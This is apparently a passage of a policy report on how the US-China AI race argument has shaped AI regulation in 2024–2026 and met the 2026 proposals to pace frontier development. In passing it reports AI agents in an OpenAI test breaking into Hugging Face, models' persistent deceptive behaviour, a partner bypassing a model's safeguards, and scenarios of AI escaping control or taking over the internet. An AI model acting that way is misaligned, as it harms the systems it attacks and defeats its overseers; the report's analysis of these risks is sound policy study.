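thezvi's own verdict is that distillation is clearly part of K3's story and nowhere near all of it. K3's record size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explains many of its gains. That seems about right. It is much harder to say how many months distillation is worth. By the estimate of Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, it has cut the American lead by at least half, but nothing in the public evidence can confirm that.

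If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies hold back more of their best work. The wider gap since November fits that prediction, but two strong American releases in one month would have widened it anyway.

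## How the argument has shaped regulation in the United States and Europe

People who cite competition with China to oppose a rule seldom say how long they expect the rule to delay AI development, although the length matters a great deal when Chinese models are only months behind. In many of the best-known cases, it is also hard to tell whether the argument changed the outcome.

### The veto of SB 1047

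California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down and take steps to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

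Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time for new burdens. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal rules would do more to preserve America's "competitive advantage against countries like China". Fortune (2024) reported that other opponents also said the bill would let China take the lead, but they complained just as much about vague wording, legal liability and harm to start-ups.

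Both letters warned that developers would leave California. Their departure would have hurt the state, but a company's move from San Francisco to Texas would not have helped China. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, noted that OpenAI hadn't criticized any provision of the bill. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, also supported the bill, so people who cared about national security were on both sides.

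Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He maintained that California had a role in regulating threats to national security. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

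Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, California's AI regulation bill, said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian Democrats in Congress had urged him to veto it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argued that large technology companies opposed the bill because it was aimed squarely at them. Concern about China may have influenced some of these people, and a veto message doesn't have to give all of a governor's reasons, but the veto is weak evidence that the AI race argument worked.

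### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House called its requirements "onerous" and said they would "threaten American technological leadership", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, citing innovation and free speech rather than China.

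The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, so the race framing did not rule out all oversight.

Politicians have pressed the argument hardest in favor of preemption, a federal override of state laws. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with even Cruz in the majority. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children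 and musicians. Most of the 99 senators surely wanted America to stay ahead of China, but they didn't accept that this required overriding the states.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needed courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

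Later proposals in Congress offered much more in return for preemption. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September Senate negotiators were discussing another bill that would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That bill would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, whereas the proposal 16 months earlier had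 offered nothing in return for preemption.

### Campaign groups

Facebook used the argument well before the fight over AI laws. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. American Edge, an advocacy group started in 2020 with Facebook's money, made a similar case against new competition laws.

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. The group said his bill would help China win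 the AI race.

Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports regulation, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June, but the primary was crowded, so the money may not have decided the result. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

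By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says they changed tactics because both parties' voters disliked the industry. In November, most of the Republicans they backed lost, and so did their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Since Democrats won the midterms, many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. The results don't show that voters considered and rejected the argument about China.

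### The state laws that passed

After his veto, Newsom recruited experts to advise the state on AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses much of the complaint about start-ups. SB 53 became law even though OpenAI had told the White House that spring that state AI laws gave China an advantage.

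Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and let independent auditors check every year whether they follow them, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. New York had dropped a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act after industry pressure. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. The audits begin in 2028, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

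OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, although much of the technology industry fought it. In a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic said it was the first AI laboratory to support the bill. OpenAI's support was a shift from its 2024 letter, which said the federal government should regulate frontier models. One likely reason is that SB 315 is largely modelled on the California and New York laws, so it added fewer conflicting duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. They are also less burdensome than SB 1047, since companies mostly write their own safety plans and the fines are small for companies of their size.

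These laws passed despite years of warnings about China, but that is poor evidence that stricter ones would pass. Companies that can accept a yearly audit might still fight a law that let a state block a model's release.

### Export controls against an American company

The race framing can also lead to more state control, because a government that considers AI models strategic assets has a reason to decide who may use them.

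On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. It probably used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, since the user never receives the trained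 parameters. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access to controlled technology under export control law, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

The stated concern was hacking. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". That dispute may explain the order better than China does. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing that applies only after a model is released.

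Two weeks later, Commerce let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reported. The law firm Mayer Brown called the export controls "unprecedented" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

Also in June, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the order doesn't require developers to take part. But OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved users, under pressure from the administration. The government reportedly finished the framework in August and kept it secret. The Center for American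 Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

Critics then used the argument about China against Washington's own restrictions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that these could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals win. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, likened mandatory vetting to Beijing's methods and predicted that later administrations would use it as a political weapon. The framework also leaves out open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", a lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had objected to other rules because they bound only Americans, but its own framework does much the same.

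### Europe's comparison with America

European companies that wanted weaker AI rules have often worried more about the United States than about China. In 2023 more than 150 executives warned that the EU's AI Act could open a productivity gap between Europe and the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act and cited global competition in general. They feared losing customers and investment rather than a Chinese superintelligence.

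American politicians brought China into the debate over European AI regulation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and warned Europeans against working with authoritarian governments that used AI for surveillance and propaganda. In 2023, OpenAI had said it might leave the EU if it could not comply with the EU's AI law.

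The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. Its Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

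The delay can be explained without China. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, European industry wanted relief, and Washington was pressing for looser digital rules. The delay also affects the use of AI much more than the building of frontier models, so it may help a hospital supplier or a bank but would do little to help Mistral catch up with OpenAI or Moonshot.

Regulation may not explain much of Europe's lag. The legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes it more to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Rules can still keep products away from Europeans. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had withheld some AI products from the EU in 2024, but Apple blamed the EU's competition rules, not the AI Act.

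### Abiri's case that weaker rules reduce security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against giving up safety rules for speed, a trade he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, but disputes that dropping the rules would make them more secure. He thinks that claim depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed AI takes away.

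On whether a lead can last, he cites users' votes on Arena, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This happened even though private investors put almost 12 times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI in 2024. Published research, leaks, cheaper computing and people changing jobs help rivals catch up.

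Such votes also made Kimi K3 look better than it was. A rival can match every American model within months without ever overtaking the newest one, as Epoch AI's figures show. Speed may therefore help to maintain a lead, but only a short one, and the question is how much a lead of a few months matters.

Abiri takes most of his evidence on delay from other fields. Companies in a British programme for testing financial products under supervision reached the market 40 percent faster than under normal authorisation. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules encourage innovation.

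These examples show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison an AI developer would make. A ten-month review is quick for a drug but would be longer than the American lead in AI. Abiri also concedes that poor rules can do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

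His security argument is stronger. He divides it into three periods, borrowed from the 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Over a horizon of about a year, the danger is cheap deception and hacking. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved stock markets. Labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms recommend content, and legal liability for ignoring foreseeable harm would all make such attacks harder. Companies have voluntarily promised some of these measures, but Abiri finds they have adopted them only sporadically.

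Over one to three years, he worries most about biological weapons, because AI could supply expertise that only a few specialists once had. Screening DNA orders, testing models before release and restricting dangerous ones would help, but companies that compete on speed have little reason to do these things thoroughly, and open-weight models make the problem worse.

Beyond three years, the danger is that developers lose control of AGI. A country that rushes to build it first might deploy a system it can't control, or fail to protect it from theft. A thief needs only a copy of the model, so a hurried American project with weak security could give China the technology the project was meant to keep from it. Abiri considers the objection that researchers must build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. He answers that researchers already have access to frontier models and still can't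 reliably fix the models' deceptive behaviour. He would let research continue in stages, as biologists did with genetic engineering after their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California.

The title describes each government loosening its rules because the other might do the same. He thinks Beijing did this when it softened its draft rules for generative AI in 2023.

National rules mainly bind companies within a country's reach, which is a problem for Abiri's argument. An American testing law wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading K3, and a labelling law wouldn't stop Russian propagandists from using unlabelled software. Abiri answers that countries need to coordinate, but that leaves open what America should do if they don't. His argument works best for rules that reduce dangers from America's own models, such as requirements for better security against theft.

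### What a delay would cost

The best reply to Abiri is that AI spreads quickly, and if a lead lasts only months, even a moderate delay can use it up. In its letter on SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz described possible sources of delay and cost: auditors had no agreed tests of AI safety, start-ups would have had to hire expensive lawyers, and a fixed threshold could soon have covered many more models. The firm had an obvious interest in saying so, but these are ordinary problems with new regulation.

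No one seems to have published a measurement of how many months a safety law has delayed a frontier developer, but a few known delays give some idea of the scale.

| Cause | Length | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| China's security assessment of Baidu's Ernie Bot, 2023 | About six months | Public release |
| Washington's order against Anthropic, 2026 | 19 days | Use of two finished models |
| Washington's access framework, 2026 | Up to 30 days | Public release |

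A six-month wait for government review could eliminate the American lead in released models, and a 30-day wait would reduce it by between an eighth and a quarter. But during the review, a company can build its next model and keep using the finished one internally, as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. If every model came out 30 days late, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each release.

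A rule that slowed the research itself would do more damage to the American lead over time. If it cut the pace of American progress by 10 percent and China kept its own pace, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year, and a six-month lead would be gone in five years. But China might also slow down if its companies learn a lot from American models.

Delaying the release of a finished model also costs a developer money, because the public can't pay for it yet and customers who need a model now may choose a Chinese one. Large developers can survive this more easily than small ones. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 makes a company wait for official approval, so the main burden of those laws is probably staff time. Companies that comply with SB 53 could report how much time it takes, which would be better evidence than anything either side has offered.

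## How the argument met the 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. By mid-September the heads of several leading American AI companies had endorsed the idea. People who opposed regulation on these companies' behalf had argued that American developers had to move fast because of China. This argument became awkward to make when some of those developers said they were moving too fast.

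On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post that had some 172 million views, Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

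On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the whole industry should slow down. Within an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct.

Agreeing on social media is easy. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That is a bigger commitment, though a company can have several reasons for putting off a share sale.

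### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but just as badly behaved could take over the entire internet.

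He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
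3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Without evaluators inside the companies, nobody could check whether they were keeping a promise to slow down.

Under the plan, as Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He thought Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were working to avoid.

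Amodei therefore also wanted to protect the lead. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he supported continued controls on chip exports and stronger measures against distillation, and he wanted the United States and its allies to try to get China to accept similar limits on its pace. Anthropic's May paper on 2028 had asked for much the same controls, but it did not explain how much of a longer lead companies would give up for safety. Amodei said in September that they could give up all of it, but no more.

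He accepts that a Chinese victory would be a disaster but still concludes that America should slow down, because he rejects the idea that restraint must slow only the West. He argues that China would slow down too if it had fewer chips and less to copy.

### How much slowing a lead permits

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, meaning China would need 12 months at its present pace to match today's best American models, and both countries have been improving equally fast. If the United States then halves its pace and China doesn't, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after 24 months.

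More generally, if the lead is *L* months and the two countries' new paces are *a* for America and *c* for China, both as fractions of the old pace, the lead lasts

*L* / (*c* − *a*) months,

as long as China is the faster of the two.

In those 24 months the United States makes only 12 months' worth of progress, so it gains 12 months for safety work, the same length as its lead. Stopping completely would use up the lead in 12 months, and slowing to three quarters of the old pace would use it up in 48, but the gain would be 12 months in both cases. Amodei can treat the lead as a budget because, as long as China keeps its old pace, the total gain is the same however the slowdown is spread out.

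The paces in this table are only examples.

| American pace | Chinese pace | A 12-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8, with fewer chips | 40 months | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75, if half its progress depends on copying | 48 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5, under an agreement | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

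America's real lead in late 2026 was probably four to eight months. If America halved its pace and China kept its own, the lead would last eight to 16 months, a gain of four to eight months. But Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. America can't gain that much time unless China also slows down or the lead grows first.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead. That would be true if China slowed equally, but if only the democracies coordinated, they would be using up that lead, even if doing so were wise.

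The calculation assumes that progress is steady and can be measured by a single number. Neither assumption may hold if AI systems take over AI research. A country that let them work at full speed might then make months of progress in weeks, and a slower rival could lose its lead much sooner than the table suggests. The calculation also allows for the lead to fall to zero, which no American government would plan to do. Keeping three months of a 12-month lead in reserve would cut the time the United States could spend at half pace from 24 months to 18.

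Copying makes the lead last longer during a slowdown. If half of China's progress comes from learning from American models, halving the American pace cuts China's to three quarters of what it was. A 12-month lead then lasts 48 months and gains 24 months. The effect would take time to appear because Chinese companies could keep learning from models already released. If it took six months, the lead would last 42 months. A rival that could only copy American models would never overtake them.

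A successful crackdown on distillation would help even more. In the same example, China would lose the copied half of its progress, and America could run at half pace without its lead shrinking, though the real copied share is probably less than half. Theft of the best American model would ruin the plan because it could end the lead in a day. Money spent on security might therefore do more for pacing than another chip rule.

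### Washington's answers

President Trump responded as if slowing down meant losing. On 14 September he posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, adding, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). None of these statements addressed Amodei's claim that a country could slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

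House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned on 13 September that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and he wrote in his essay that pacing does not mean halting training.

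Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks likewise told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But if a slower pace helps China, it helps China just as much when the companies choose it. So the danger from China can't be the whole reason for preferring a voluntary slowdown to a compulsory one.

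A better reason is that a company can drop a voluntary slowdown as soon as a Chinese rival gets close, while a law takes time to repeal. But a company that slows down alone loses business to American competitors that don't, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Sacks also had objections unrelated to China. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said the companies were afraid of being sued if their products caused a damaging cyberattack.

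Bessent's position was not far from Amodei's. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, he said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Bessent was due to lead the American side in talks with China that month, and the Center for American Progress urged both governments to use the talks to begin discussing the pace of development.

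Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS that the United States should move "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (2026). His argument was more about engineering than about China when he and Amodei appeared one after the other at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September. According to 정's report from the event, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (2026), he said that speed and safety were not a trade-off, that companies could hold back products they hadn't shown to be safe, and that no new laws were needed.

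That is a reasonable answer to the danger from products on sale, but it doesn't cover the incident that had alarmed Amodei. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at OpenAI, so holding back the product would not have stopped them.

Huang's view had also hardened. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Hsiao (2026) noted in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang had also suggested the alarm about AI hacking doubled as a sales pitch. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, so Huang's own warnings about slowing down deserve the same skepticism.

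Some commentators agreed with Trump. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that the president was right that whoever wins AI wins. This worry has some merit, because the United States would use up its lead by slowing down alone, and nobody can measure that lead very well. If Washington believed it was 12 months ahead but was really four months ahead, and slowed to half pace, China would catch up in eight months instead of 24. Supporters of pacing would need to measure Chinese models often and be willing to speed up again, and both are hard if the best models are secret.

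### Beijing's answers

Officials and experts in China objected to the plan for nearly the opposite reason, because they thought it was meant to keep China behind. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

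Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, said that Trump's officials aimed to preserve American dominance and that the companies hoped a slowdown would stop Chinese rivals from catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said, and predicted that no company would really slow down.

Containment is a fair name for part of the plan, since Amodei openly wanted to restrict China's chips and its access to American models whether or not China agreed to anything. It describes the rest poorly, because an American government that cared only about holding China back could keep the export controls and let its own companies develop AI at full speed, as Trump wanted.

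Ma's prediction has held up fairly well so far. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, and the record on Epoch AI's index had risen at about twice its usual pace since June. The companies had probably begun much of that work before September, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But observers in Beijing would have seen no sign of American restraint in the models.

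Other Chinese analysts suggested a financial motive. Amodei published his essay the day after news broke that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, head of a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies were moving "from racers to rule-setters". He thought talk of a slowdown could also help Anthropic present weaker growth as responsible behaviour. That is possible, but a company about to sell shares would not usually want to announce that its industry might accidentally take over the internet, so the timing does not show whether Amodei's motive was financial.

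Some of the anger came from Chinese researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek published the day after Amodei's essay. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised programming within about a year, and he mourns the loss of a craft he loves. He keeps going because other companies would build the same models without him, which is the argument for speed applied to his own work. He doesn't trust Anthropic to share powerful AI with everyone, and he compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced systems to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

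Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but she found overwhelming support for the post on the sites where Chinese technologists gather. She says that until recently these people thought they shared a mixture of idealism and business sense with their American counterparts, but they are starting to conclude that the Americans are driven only by hostility to China. When she explained Amodei's reasoning that democracies must lead in AI and so must withhold chips, a Chinese acquaintance found it too simple to be the real motive.

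Amodei's third step requires Chinese companies and officials to believe that American warnings about AI are sincere, and the chip controls give them a reason to doubt it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They see restrictions as something to trade away, and want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Amodei wants to talk to China while keeping the controls in place, which offers Beijing much less.

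### Who decides how much caution is affordable

Critics in the United States also doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The plan asks governments to impose evaluators on every frontier company, so it is not pure self-regulation. But its references to China give the companies a lot of discretion. If the United States can be only as cautious as its lead allows, then whoever estimates the lead also decides how cautious it can be. Some of the best-known estimates come from Anthropic's own staff and papers. A company that wanted to resume full speed could announce that China was catching up, and outsiders would struggle to prove it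 wrong. Independent testing of Chinese models, like the British and American institutes' work on Kimi K3, would make outsiders less dependent on the companies' claims.

Bauschard's deeper objection is that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control and change the whole world, but in discussing China he assumes that the same systems will obediently serve one government against another. If they might not obey, the winner's nationality matters less than he suggests. Amodei could reply that he fears both dangers and doesn't know which will come first. But the two dangers call for opposite responses, and his essay settles the conflict by proposing to slow down by no more than the lead, which always puts the fear of China first once the lead runs out.

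Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. By that reasoning, a slower American pace has a benefit that the table leaves out, because it gives China less reason to panic. The chip controls are meant to widen the American lead, which would give China more reason to panic.

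### The White House Accord

Two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies dated 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

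On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Nvidia's inclusion is a little surprising given what Huang had said about new rules, though the commitments are voluntary.

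Trump could accept measures like these without giving up his position on China. An auditor or a safety team may find reasons to delay a model, but neither limits how fast a company improves its models, so the measures have almost no direct effect on the American lead. The accord took up this part of Amodei's plan, while the argument about China applies to the part that would slow American companies down.

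### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from entirely taking over the building of their successors, and would pace frontier AI development in general. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

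In the second essay, Amodei keeps the same view of China. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three chip bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

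Amodei also declined an exchange that other companies had wanted. He thinks a federal law should be a minimum that states can go beyond in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. This makes it harder to accuse him of using China to escape regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees with him about China, liability and the states, but objects from the opposite side. He thinks Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". Amodei would reply that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can also set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could stop trying to beat OpenAI without much affecting America's lead over China.

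Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

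Taken literally, that position ranks losing control above losing to China. In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" without fair use. An American company that reached a limit without good enough safeguards would have to stop, as in the first row of the table, and a Chinese rival 12 months behind would reach the same limit a year later. If the safeguards took longer than that, and China had not accepted the limits, the American company would have to choose between following its rule and keeping its lead.

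The limits also need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (a lower score is better). On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward and can gain abilities without getting better at predicting text.

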